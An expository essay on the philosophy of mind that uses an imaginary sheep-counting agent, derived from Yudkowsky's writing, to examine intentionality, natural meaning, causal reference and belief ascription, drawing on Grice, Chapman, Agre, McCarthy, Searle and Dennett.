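# Whether a sheep-counting agent has beliefs, and what makes an internal state meaningful

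## The question and the terms it needs

The sheep-counting agent, or sheep agent for short, is an imaginary device in the philosophy of mind. It keeps a running count of the sheep out at pasture and looks for sheep as long as the count is above zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, proposed it in an online discussion to argue that an internal state needs only to be causally connected to the world in this way and used by the agent to be meaningful. The device is a convenient test for theories of belief because it is simple enough to write out in full, so people can agree on how it works even if they disagree about whether it has beliefs.

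The agent has one counter, n, which starts at zero with the whole flock in the fold. It follows this rule:

- when a sheep goes out through the gate, add one to n;
- when a sheep comes in through the gate, subtract one from n;
- at dusk, for as long as n is above zero, search the pasture and drive home any sheep that turns up.

If five sheep go out and two wander back, n is 3 at dusk. The agent then goes out to search, and n drops by one for each sheep it drives home. The search stops when n reaches zero. n always equals exits minus returns, which is the number of sheep outside as long as the gate is the only way in or out and no sheep is born or dies in the pasture.

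Is the agent's state "n = 3" a belief that three sheep are out? A shepherd at the same gate, who saw the same sheep pass and went searching for the same reason, would have such a belief. A tally scratched on the gatepost also stands for three sheep, but nobody thinks the gatepost has beliefs. The agent falls somewhere between the two, and we need some terms to say where.

### Aboutness, content and fit

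Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of a car's fuel gauge, where the position of the needle is about the amount of petrol in the tank. The word has little to do with doing something on purpose, since intentions are just one of many kinds of mental state that have intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and fears. A mental state can also be about something that doesn't exist. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, points out that a person can want to ride a unicorn.

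Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have it and that nothing else does. The fuel gauge looks like a counterexample. The usual reply is that the gauge has only derived intentionality, which means that its aboutness depends on someone's interpretation or purpose. The sign "%", for example, means per cent because people agreed to use it that way. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone interpreting it. Thoughts are the standard candidate, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes, people could think about percentages before they had any convention for writing them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects a sharp distinction between original and derived intentionality, because he thinks that what human thoughts are about also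 depends on something else, natural selection.

The agent's counter is hard to classify under this distinction. Its designer built it to count sheep and may have written "sheep" on the casing, and that label's meaning is certainly derived. But if the label were removed, the counter would still rise and fall with the number of sheep and still send the agent out at dusk.

The content of a state is how it represents the world as being, and it determines when the state is true or false. Two states can be about the same things and still differ in content. In an example from Speaks, a man may believe that the world's most famous sheep is famous without believing that Dolly the sheep is famous, although both phrases refer to the same animal. So even if n = 3 is about the three animals on the hill, its content might be that three sheep are out, or that exits exceed returns by three.

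Two states can also share a content and differ in what ought to happen when the world fails to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* retells Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopper who buys what is on a list while a detective follows and writes down what the shopper buys. The two lists may be identical. If the shopping differs from the shopper's list, the shopper has bought the wrong things and the list stays as it is, but if it differs from the detective's list, the detective should correct the list. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, ought to match the world, while a desire or an intention calls for the world to match it.

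The agent's rule has something like both directions of fit. As sheep pass through the gate, n changes to match the flock. The zero at which the search stops works more like the shopper's list, because the agent changes the pasture to match it.

### The sense in which tree rings mean age

The verb "mean" also has a weaker use, as when smoke means fire or the rings of a stump mean the age of the tree. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called this natural meaning and noticed that what is meant in this way must be true. Nobody can sensibly say that a patient's spots meant measles but that he didn't have measles. By contrast, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can sensibly add that it isn't and that the conductor has made a mistake.

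Tree rings show how strict the guarantee is. Twelve rings ordinarily mean that a tree lived for twelve years, but a tree may add no ring in a very bad season. *Widespread locally-absent rings in tree-ring records across the Northern Hemisphere*, a synthesis of more than 2,300 records, reports one absent ring for every 240 visible ones. Some stands have far more absent rings. In a pitch pine plantation that *Missing Rings, Synchronous Growth, and Ecological Disturbance* describes, the 1992 ring was missing from between 43% and 100% of the trees, depending on where the seed came from.

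Suppose a thirteen-year-old tree has twelve rings. In Grice's natural sense, the rings do not mean twelve years, even falsely, because the tree is not twelve. Any error is made by whoever counts the rings and writes down "twelve". According to Past Global Changes, the risk of this error is one of the main reasons specialists date wood by matching ring patterns instead of counting rings.

The counter's natural meaning works the same way. Suppose a wolf eats one of the three sheep outside, leaving two, but n stays at 3. In the natural sense, n = 3 no longer means that three sheep are out. A belief that three sheep are out would now be false, but natural meaning cannot be false. Philosophers therefore generally suppose that thoughts have non-natural meaning, which can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* compare thoughts with two more familiar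 cases. Smoke has natural meaning that nobody assigned to it, and the symbols of formal logic have non-natural meaning that people did assign. Thoughts would have non-natural meaning that nobody assigned, and the difficulty is explaining where that meaning comes from.

### Seven proposed requirements for belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something, roughly, as taking it to be the case. This needn't involve doubt or reflection. People believe that they have heads, for example. Many philosophers identify belief by its role, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide into the events that typically cause a belief, the actions it typically causes, and its interactions with other mental states. On this view, a belief combines with goals and other beliefs to guide action. Philosophers disagree about what else a belief needs. Seven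 proposals bear on the sheep agent, though few philosophers would insist on all of them.

1. Tracking. The state varies reliably with something outside because that thing causes it to. The agent meets this requirement as long as its gate works, since each passing sheep moves the counter. Tracking alone comes cheap, however. Allen mentions the ridges in underwater sand, which track the direction of the waves without making the sea floor a cognitive device.

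2. Use in steering. Beliefs are "maps by means of which we steer", in a phrase from F. P. Ramsey and David Armstrong that Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, quotes. The agent meets this requirement too, because n starts and stops the search. Wear on the gate's hinge also tracks the traffic of sheep, but no search depends on it.

3. The possibility of error. Believers can be wrong, so the state must be capable of misrepresentation, which means having a content that is false on a given occasion. The agent's case is in doubt. After the wolf's visit n is wrong if it is about sheep outside, and right if it is about passings through the gate. A stricter version, which Allen considers, asks that the system itself can tell when its representations mislead, as people can when they distrust their eyes. The agent has no means of doing that.

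4. A definite subject matter. A state that dogs set off, and that foxes set off in bad light, might mean "dog" and sometimes be false, or mean "dog or fox" and be true each time. Where the facts about a system leave such a choice open, its content is indeterminate. This requirement is in doubt for the agent, whose counter might be about sheep, sheep noses or passings through a gate. It is in doubt for some animals as well. Stich asks what a rat represents when it has learned to press a bar whenever a light comes on, given that the rat's internal state goes with the light, with the switch behind the light, and with the fact that pressing will now produce food.

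5. Availability when the object is absent, and for more than one purpose. Someone who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites can bring it up days later, with no snail in sight, to entertain a child or to settle an argument. The agent meets half of this: n persists while the sheep are behind the hill, but it serves only the search at dusk.

6. Inferential links to other states. A person who believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, will typically come to believe the other. The agent fails here as it stands. Even with a flock of twenty, nothing in it leads from three sheep out to seventeen in the fold.

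7. Consciousness. The philosopher Declan Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel conviction or to be disposed to feel it. Nothing in the agent's rule gives a reason to think that it feels anything, and whether belief requires feeling is itself in doubt.

Some proposals are more demanding. Donald Davidson argued that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and must be able to interpret speech to have that concept. This would exclude dogs and infants as well as the sheep agent. Mandelbaum and Ballarini remark that most theories of belief allow creatures without language to have beliefs.

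Dispositionalists would object to so much attention to the counter. They hold that to believe something is to be prone to act and react in certain ways, and that inner workings matter only because they support this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head. But dispositionalism does not obviously support crediting the sheep agent with beliefs, since all it does is search once a day.

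### Representation, belief and experience

Discussions of such devices often treat three questions as one: whether the device's internal state represents anything, whether that state is a belief, and whether the device experiences anything.

A state that tracks something, and guides behaviour because it does so, is a functional representation. It may still not be a belief. Fred Dretske, whose theory Stich was discussing, gave the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point the bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Dretske held that the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but that the bacteria believe nothing. He thought belief requires an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning. He regarded how rich the set must be as a matter of where to draw the boundary of the word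 "belief", so the question whether n = 3 is a belief may be less deep than it sounds.

Another reason to keep representation and belief apart is that, as Speaks notes, a theorist can ask what makes a state a belief separately from what gives it its content. A shepherd may believe that three sheep are out, while a thief wants three sheep to be out. Explaining the content they share would not explain why one state is a belief and the other a desire.

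A throbbing pain is an experience, but philosophers disagree about whether it represents anything. People keep most of their beliefs while thinking of something else, or of nothing. A belief can therefore exist without being conscious at that moment, although it might still require a creature capable of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* asks whether consciousness and intentionality depend on each other in either direction or are quite separate aspects of mind. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers would at least say that solving the problem of intentionality does not automatically solve the problem of consciousness.

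Someone might grant that n = 3 is a functional representation but deny that it has the meaning our thoughts have. Their reason might be that the counter is too isolated to be a belief, that the agent feels nothing, or that human thoughts have some further property that tracking and use can never supply. A state is meaningful in the stronger sense if it has whatever our thoughts are supposed to have beyond functional representation. Whether any such thing exists is part of the dispute.

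## The shepherd's bucket and the sheep-counting agent

The sheep agent is based on *The Simple Truth*, a story Yudkowsky wrote to defend an everyday notion of truth. In it, a shepherd who lives before the invention of formal mathematics lets the flock out each morning and has to get every sheep back into the fold by night, because wolves kill any that stay outside. Searching the fields takes hours, and most evenings no sheep are left to find. But when the shepherd gives up early, about one time in ten a sheep is dead in the morning, and tossing divination sticks doesn't improve the odds.

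The shepherd then starts opening the gate only a little way, dropping a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves and taking one out for each that returns. An empty bucket means the day's work is over. The method fails a few times at first. One day the bucket already has pebbles in it when the shepherd starts, and another day the shepherd tosses in a few for amusement. Both times, the shepherd spends several hours searching for sheep that don't exist.

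### Where the magic is supposed to be

Most of the story is an argument about why the bucket works. Mark, an official who has come to confiscate the magic pebbles, fills his own bucket and can't see why its level should be less magical than the shepherd's. The shepherd answers that an empty bucket is magical if and only if the pastures are empty, echoing the logician Alfred Tarski's remark that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Mark objects that sheep can't interact with buckets. When the shepherd points out that a pebble goes in whenever a sheep goes by, Mark concludes that the magic must come from the shepherd.

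In reply, the shepherd points to a cloth flap on the gate. A passing sheep pushes the flap aside, which automatically releases a pebble from a reservoir into the bucket. The cloth is sold under the name Sensory Modality by a firm called Natural Selections, so the flap plainly stands for the senses. The shepherd compares it to seeing one's shoelaces. Light bounces off them, enters the eye and sets off a chain of neurons that ends in a belief about shoelaces. Mark asks at what point the pebble becomes magic. The shepherd, briefly confused, can only say that the system is for keeping track of sheep.

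Autrey, the shepherd's apprentice, wants a deeper explanation and suggests that the bucket has an "about-ness relation to the pastures". When Mark compares this to a voodoo doll, Autrey asks him to use a word like "intentionality" instead. Yudkowsky's joke is that these words explain no more than "magic" did. The shepherd swaps a pebble from the bucket for one off the ground, and the count still works. Then he throws another pebble away and declares that the one in Mark's hand is part of the bucket, which also works as long as Mark holds on to it. So only the total and what changes it matter, not the particular stones or container. Mark hopes that extra pebbles will bring extra sheep, but the trick lies in "making sheep control pebbles". The shepherd has already tried something similar with paperclips and hidden dollar bills, and adding one paperclip too many produced no extra dollar.

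This explains why the bucket works, but not how thoughts get their meaning. A commenter on LessWrong made this complaint about the story in 2010, under a post called *Consciousness*, which asked how a brain state, physically just a region in a space of possible configurations, could be about anything. The commenter noted that the same pebbles might have counted elephants, and that they count sheep because of how the shepherd uses them. If thoughts also owed their meaning to human interpretation, the explanation would be circular, since interpreting is itself a kind of thinking. The flap doesn't help with this because, although it saves the shepherd a chore, the shepherd still looks into the bucket and decides whether to go out.

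### Tracing a thought back to its causes

Yudkowsky's *Causal Reference* (2012), another LessWrong post, is about thoughts rather than buckets. In it, he argues against epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain causes conscious experience but that experience has no effects. He asks how anyone could think about something that never affects their brain. He imagines a programmer who adds two hidden variables to a simulated world, each with two possible values. Whenever a certain man in that world sneezes, one variable takes its second value and the other takes its first. Neither variable affects anything else. The man might happen to wonder whether some variable turns to 1 when he sneezes, but nothing in his world could make that thought about one variable instead of the other, or settle which value he means by "1".

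It is easier to say what ordinary thoughts are about, because people form them to explain what they sense. Someone who goes outdoors at different times might find it sometimes bright and warm, and sometimes dark and cool. To explain the pattern, this person supposes that something called "Sun" causes brightness and warmth when its state is 1, and darkness and coolness when its state is 0. Yudkowsky asks why this thought should be about the sun rather than an anteater in Venezuela. His answer is that if we trace the sensations back to their real causes, we find the sun and never the anteater.

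Yudkowsky compares conditional probabilities to explain why "Sun" = 1 means that the sun is in the sky, and not that the Earth is hiding it. He supposes that there is a 95% chance of a bright sensation when the sun is visible. To complete the example, we can add that the chance is 2% when the sun is hidden, and that the person's model predicts brightness with a chance of 90% when "Sun" is 1 and 5% when it is 0. The model's 90% and 5% are close to the real 95% and 2% if 1 stands for the visible sun, but far from the 2% and 95% they would have to match if 1 stood for the hidden sun. So 1 means that the sun is visible. The choice of numeral is arbitrary, and someone who used 0 for the state that brings brightness would mean the visible sun by 0.

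The theory allows people to think about things they can't currently observe. Yudkowsky considers a spaceship that has travelled so far that no signal from it can ever reach us. We can still think about it because we saw people build it and have learned from other observations that matter doesn't vanish. The causes of all these observations include the ship and the laws that keep it in existence.

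Yudkowsky at first thought he had seen nothing like this in philosophy. Commenters pointed out that it resembles the causal theory of reference, which holds that a word refers to something through a causal chain leading back to it. Yudkowsky conceded that philosophers had already used such theories in arguments about consciousness. In a standard example that one commenter gave, a being on the far side of the galaxy might by coincidence form an accurate picture of Winston Churchill and get the facts of his life right, but it would not be thinking about Churchill, because no causal path connects the two.

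One difficulty is that the sun, the sunlight in the air and the activity in the retina are all links in the chain that causes the bright sensation. Yudkowsky's probabilities distinguish between two states of the sun, but not between the sun and its light, because whenever the sun is visible its light is arriving. The warmth the person feels helps rule out the retina, since nothing there warms the skin, but it doesn't rule out sunlight, which causes both the warmth and the brightness.

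### The reply that introduced the agent

The sheep agent first appears in the comments on *Causal Reference*. A commenter who defended epiphenomenalism accepted that pebbles can stand for sheep if people use them that way, and that tree rings signify age. But he wanted an account of the original intentionality of thoughts, and he doubted that a being without consciousness could mean anything. Yudkowsky quoted the passage about the cloth flap, and the commenter asked how that addressed his point.

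Yudkowsky answered that he could build an agent with "an internal mental bucket" that tracks the sheep in the pasture, and that would keep looking until they had all returned. "From an outside standpoint", he wrote, this bucket is meaningful because it meets two conditions:

- a causal process correlates it with the sheep;
- the agent makes use of this correlation to steer towards a future in which all the sheep are back.

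The agent does more than the flap, because it also takes over the shepherd's job of reading the count and acting on it. A system has a functional representation of the flock if its internal state tracks the flock and guides its actions. Both conditions are necessary. The worn hinge meets only the first. An agent that rolled a die at dusk and searched until it had found that many sheep would meet only the second, because its number would have nothing to do with the flock. One can still object that somebody built the agent, so its count gets its meaning from the builder's purposes, as the pebbles got theirs from the shepherd's.

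Yudkowsky also tried to explain why aboutness seems to people to be something more. He argued that the sensation of aboutness is what it feels like from the inside to be such an agent. He added that people have an explicit model of themselves and of the world, so they can picture their thoughts as a map that matches a territory, and that the brain simplifies this picture by treating the match as a basic property of the thought itself. The match actually depends, he said, on a network of causes that runs through the senses, which an outside observer could trace, but not by inspecting a single state. He concluded that nothing was left to explain.

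The one-counter agent fits the account of meaning far better than the account of the feeling of aboutness. It has no model of itself, so it can't picture its count as matching anything or make the simplifying mistake. The rest of the explanation assumes that being the agent feels like something, which the commenter would deny. Someone could therefore accept that the two conditions are enough for the counter to mean something and still think Yudkowsky hasn't explained that feeling.

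### Thirty-seven sheep and a count of one

The two conditions are easiest to apply when everything works. Suppose 37 sheep leave one at a time, so n = 37. Then 35 return one at a time, and n falls to 2. The last two squeeze through together, and the gate registers a single sheep. Now n = 1, but no sheep are out. The agent goes to look for a sheep that isn't there, and under its rule it will never stop looking.

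A commenter on *Causal Reference* had trouble saying exactly what makes a bucket an inaccurate model of the sheep rather than an accurate model of something else, though it is natural to call the counter wrong. Another commenter suggested treating the error as part of what the count represents. On this view, if a device systematically counts two sheep leaving together as one, its count represents the number of sheep minus the number of such pairs.

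The suggestion is easy to write out in full. Let s be the number of sheep outside, a the number of pairs that the gate has taken for one sheep on the way out, and b the number of pairs that it has taken for one sheep on the way in. Then

n = s − a + b.

In the example, s = 0, a = 0 and b = 1. On this reading n should be 1, and it is, so the counter has made no mistake.

Anyone who knew how often pairs slip through could use the formula to correct the count. As an account of what n is about, though, it makes error impossible. If a wolf eats a sheep in the pasture, we can say that n represents the sheep outside plus the sheep eaten. If the shepherd tosses five pebbles into the bucket for fun, we can say that the bucket represents the sheep outside plus the pebbles tossed in. Whatever goes wrong, we can add the difference between n and s to the content, and the result, n = s + (n − s), is true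 for any number. The counter would then have only what Grice called natural meaning, as tree rings do, and n = 1 could not be false.

Yudkowsky's first condition, correlation, if anything favours the commenter's reading, because n always matches s − a + b but matches s only when no pair has slipped through. The condition about use gives a better reason to say that n is wrong. Searching makes sense when there are sheep on the hill, because the agent can find them and drive them home, and n falls as each one comes in. But searching can't correct the error when the gate has miscounted a pair.

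The shepherd in *The Simple Truth* reasons similarly, taking a fruitless search or a dead sheep as a sign that the bucket is off, and sometimes adjusts the level out of concern for the sheep. The agent follows a rule without any such concern. We can call its endless search a failure only if we assume that the search is for bringing sheep home, and it is not obvious what in the agent makes that so. Theories that appeal to selection or design try to justify this assumption, and we will test them with the case of the toad.

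### Sheep, noses or passings

Even if a counter never fails, there is some doubt about what it counts. In the 2010 thread, a commenter who described himself as a reductionist argued that the automatic system could just as well be counting sheep noses. It could also be counting the times a sheep passes the cloth, rather than the sheep themselves. He thought the pebbles stand for the sheep in the field only when we add the shepherd.

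A small calculation supports him. Suppose that the gate works perfectly, and that on any evening there are zero, one, two or three sheep outside, with equal probability. With four equally likely possibilities, someone who hasn't seen the counter has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the number of sheep. Reading n removes all of it. In the notation of information theory, where H is uncertainty and I is the information that one quantity carries about another,

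I(n; sheep) = H(sheep) − H(sheep | n) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

Each sheep has one nose, so the number of noses outside is also zero, one, two or three with equal probability. Knowing n removes all uncertainty about that number, so n carries 2 bits about noses. The same is true of the number of times a sheep has gone out minus the number of times one has come in, and of the number of sheep's legs outside, which is 0, 4, 8 or 12. Watching the agent for longer won't distinguish between these quantities as long as they keep rising and falling together.

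They do differ on unusual days. The table below shows five evenings. "Signals" is the number of times the gate has registered a sheep going out minus the number of times it has registered one coming in.

| What has happened | Sheep outside | Noses outside | Passings, out minus in | Signals, out minus in | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sheep go out | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three go out, a wolf eats one | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
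| Three go out, one has a lamb | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three go out, one has two heads | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 37 go out and come back, the last two together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The count matches the signals every time, the passings in four cases out of five, and the sheep in two. So if n were about whatever it correlates with best, it would be about events at the gate, and the wolf, the lamb and the squeezed pair would never make it wrong. The count matches a cause better the closer that cause is to the counter, which was also the problem with the sun and its light.

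The commenter considered whether a finer sensor might help. On this view, the machine's "resolution" is too low to tell sheep from noses, while the shepherd's brain has enough. He didn't like this view because it leaves open how much resolution is enough for meaning, and whether a coarse machine refers to nothing or to some blob that includes sheep, noses and passings.

He compared the problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* separates that thesis, which concerns whole sentences, from a similar one about what individual words refer to. The question of whether the agent is counting sheep or noses is closer to the thesis about words, since it concerns which things are being counted. Quine's claim about translation was that there is no fact to find, not just that evidence is missing. Similarly, one can say that it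 is hard to discover whether the agent is counting sheep or noses, or that there is nothing to discover.

In *Mixed Reference* (2012), Yudkowsky explains how a claim about everyday objects such as apples can be true even though physics doesn't mention apples. The claim needs only a truth condition that sorts detailed physical states of the world into those that fit it and those that don't. "Three sheep are out" and "three sheep noses are out" sort nearly all real evenings the same way, but they sort an evening with a two-headed sheep differently. Nothing in the agent assigns that evening to either group. A person unsure which of the two claims they believed could at least think about the two-headed case and decide.

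### Keeping count as an activity

David Chapman, who writes about the limits of rational methods, retells the story of the pebbles on his website, Meaningness. He begins with a proof by induction that an empty bucket always means an empty pasture. The number of pebbles in the bucket and the number of sheep in the pasture both start at zero, and each sheep that passes changes both numbers by the same amount. Chapman accepts the proof but thinks it doesn't explain what makes the pebbles represent the sheep.

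Chapman imagines a woman from the next town who walks by on her way to the fair with 37 pebbles in a bucket, when there happen to be 37 sheep in the pasture. Her pebbles could be physically identical to the shepherd's, but presumably they don't represent the sheep. Chapman says this is because the shepherd keeps working to make his pebbles correspond to the sheep and she doesn't. He concludes that representation belongs to the whole history of interaction between bucket, pebbles, shepherd, sheep and gate, and that nobody could find it by looking at a single moment.

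Much of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, and Chapman says that *The Simple Truth* draws many of the same conclusions. The woman's bucket fails the correlation condition, because if one sheep went home she would still have 37 pebbles. Yudkowsky also denied that meaning is an intrinsic property of a single state. Chapman goes further by adding that beliefs aren't in the head, but the example doesn't show that. A belief could be in the head even if what makes it a belief lies partly outside, just as a footprint is in the mud even though it is a footprint only because a foot pressed there.

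Chapman also disagrees with the proof, which assumes that pebbles and sheep come in definite numbers. Soft pebbles break, so a person looking into a bucket may see six pebbles, or five and a small stone, or four with some flakes and sand. Somebody has to choose stones that will hold together and judge which bits count as pebbles. Counting sheep takes judgement too. Chapman mentions animals with two heads, and he advises a shepherd who sees a ewe go out fat and come back thin to expect an extra lamb and adjust the count.

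This advice bears on a question someone asked in the 2010 thread about what the shepherd has that the automatic system with the cloth flap lacks. For one thing, the shepherd is ready to change the count when it no longer fits the sheep. On the evening with the new lamb, the agent stops searching after three animals have come in and leaves the fourth to the wolves. The shepherd, whose bucket has held the same pebbles, goes out again. That gives some reason to say that the shepherd's count is about sheep and not about passings, and the simple agent gives no such reason. A more elaborate agent could, if it had a second way of detecting sheep and corrected n whenever the two disagreed.

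Chapman warns that the pebbles are a deliberately simple case. They depend on close and constant causal contact, but people can think about things they are cut off from and about hypothetical things. Yudkowsky's spaceship example is meant to cover distant things, but it doesn't cover hypothetical ones, which cause nothing.

The sheep agent is not in constant contact with the sheep either. Drossbucket's *The middle distance* (2019) describes an idea from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who traces the beginnings of representation to tracking that continues when contact stops. Smith imagines a "super-sunflower" that keeps turning at the sun's pace while a redwood blocks the light, so it faces roughly the right way when the sun reappears. In another of his examples, an error-checking code, a computer stores a string of 32 binary digits and, separately, the number of ones in it, say 19.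 If a cosmic ray flips a digit, the stored 19 must stay the same for the computer to detect the damage.

The agent's counter is like the stored 19, because nothing that happens in the pasture changes it. This independence lets it stand for sheep it can't detect, but also lets it become wrong when the wolf comes. Smith regards such cases as forerunners of meaning, and thinks full intentionality requires a much richer pattern of contact and separation.

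Restoring contact with the world also takes effort. In *Reference*, Chapman gives the example of a bank, which connects the entry "David Chapman" in its database with him by checking identities. This process is complicated and never perfectly reliable.

The computer scientist Philip Agre (1988), in *Writing and Representation*, found the same kind of work in his own attempts to keep count. While lettering the sections of a long text, he tried to remember the current letter as he looked for the next break. When he got there, he didn't know whether the letter in his head was the one he had just used or the one to use next, so he had to go back and check. He had a similar problem the first time he ran five miles, on a quarter-mile track. He could remember a number, but not whether it was the number of laps he had finished or the number he was due to say at the line, so he ran a couple of extra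 laps to be sure. Agre concluded that even a number in one's own head doesn't make its own meaning clear, and that relating it to what one is doing takes interpretation.

Agre contrasted himself with a program that has a variable for the last lap and a fixed procedure for updating it. The sheep agent also has a variable and a fixed procedure for updating it, so it never has to work out what its 3 stands for. But the numeral alone doesn't determine what it stands for, either in the agent or in Agre's head. Suppose a second agent starts each morning with n at 1 and searches at dusk for as long as n is above 1. It will behave just like the first, but when its counter reads 3, two sheep are out. The 3 stands for three sheep in the first agent and two in the second because of where each starts its count and when each stops searching.

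## The thermostat, and ascribing beliefs because they predict

Someone might call n = 3 a belief simply because doing so helps people predict or repair the sheep agent. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended this approach in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) for an even simpler device, a thermostat. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy credited the thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He said it has no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

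McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behavior, or repair or improve it. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful. For example, people can understand a thermostat well without mentioning beliefs, and McCarthy said he insisted on ascribing them partly to provoke those who thought such talk sloppy.

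His own heating system was a better example of why ascribing beliefs is useful. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was true. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Ascribing beliefs had at least given him two hypotheses to check. Similarly, if the sheep agent is roaming the hill at midnight while the fold is full, its owner may say "it thinks one is still out" and inspect the gate instead of the motor.

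McCarthy didn't think people could ascribe whatever beliefs they liked. To ascribe beliefs to a machine, on his account, is to choose a rule B(s, p) that determines, for each state s of the machine, which sentences p it believes. The machine need not contain any sentences. He judged the rule as a whole:

- the beliefs should be fairly consistent and include obvious consequences of one another;
- they should change sensibly as information comes in;
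- together with the machine's goals, they should account for what it does;
- if two rules account for the same facts, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone gets none.

The sheep agent searches whenever n is above zero, so two beliefs, "some sheep are out" and "no sheep are out", are enough to explain whether it is searching. But they don't explain why it needs to find three sheep before it stops on one evening and two on another. McCarthy's criteria therefore favour beliefs about numbers, though they don't favour sheep over noses, since "two noses are out" would explain the same behaviour. McCarthy expected such rival interpretations to be rare, and compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two solutions unless it is very short. The agent's counter only ever goes up or down by one, so its behaviour is like a very short cryptogram, simple enough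 to fit more than one interpretation.

### Searle's retort

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought McCarthy's claim refuted itself. The paper is famous for the Chinese room, an argument that running a program is never enough for understanding, but Searle discussed the thermostat in a digression. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he gave no argument for this. He thought people talk as McCarthy did because tools extend our own purposes, so we naturally describe them in mental terms, but only as a metaphor.

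Searle asked what it would take for a thermostat, "that hunk of metal on the wall", to have real beliefs. Such beliefs would need content and a direction of fit, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. He also thought that if the thermostat has beliefs, so do the telephone and the light switch, and then nobody could learn what distinguishes minds from everything else by studying machines.

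McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery, only to systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed by ascribing beliefs. For example, a child can learn that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot and turning off the furnace. McCarthy compared the thermostat to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need a number system just for sets with at most one member.

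This deals with the telephone, but not with everything on Searle's list. The sheep agent's counter has something like a content and a direction of fit, yet the agent can't hold n = 3 weakly or nervously. McCarthy could say that only richer believers can hold beliefs in these ways, just as only some numbers are divisible by three. Searle also demanded that the difference between minds and other things be intrinsic to them. Otherwise, he said, a beholder could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. This demand is harder to meet, because McCarthy's reply mentions "someone's knowledge", and a child and a heating engineer know different things about a thermostat.

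### Predicting what a believer will do

Daniel Dennett accepted that belief has to do with prediction, but denied that whether something has beliefs depends on who is observing it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a first rule, we assume it believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience.

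Suppose a visitor watches three sheep leave past the sheep agent's gate. The visitor assumes the agent believes three sheep are out and wants them home, and correctly predicts that it will search at dusk. This way of predicting fails if the last two sheep squeeze back in together. The visitor expects the agent to know they are home, since they passed right by the gate, but it keeps searching. Dennett allows for false beliefs but says each needs a special explanation. To give one here, the visitor has to leave the intentional stance and find out how the gate works.

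Dennett says that a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On his view, it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it, and there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs. He considers the objection that this would make his lectern a believer, since we could say it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answers that this interpretation adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

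The method can also attribute too many beliefs. Dennett first assumes that an agent is perfectly rational, then revises downwards as needed. Mark Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, points out that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would at first count as believing every theorem. He argues that there is no good general way to revise this, because a mathematician may follow very complex reasoning in one field and fail at something simpler in another. For the agent with a flock of twenty, the method would attribute the beliefs that three sheep are out and that seventeen are in. The second belief doesn't help predict what the agent will do, so McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs would remove it.

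### Making the thermostat richer

Dennett himself thinks the belief "the room is too cold" attributes too much to the thermostat, which has no concept of heat. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So he replaces the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. Only the wiring links these letters to a particular room and boiler.

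He then gradually adds to the device, giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more sources and more uses, and leaves fewer other jobs that the whole system could do. The basic thermostat would work just as well in a water tank, but the enriched one would detect the move and change its states. According to Dennett, we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room once we can't think of any other setting in which it would work.

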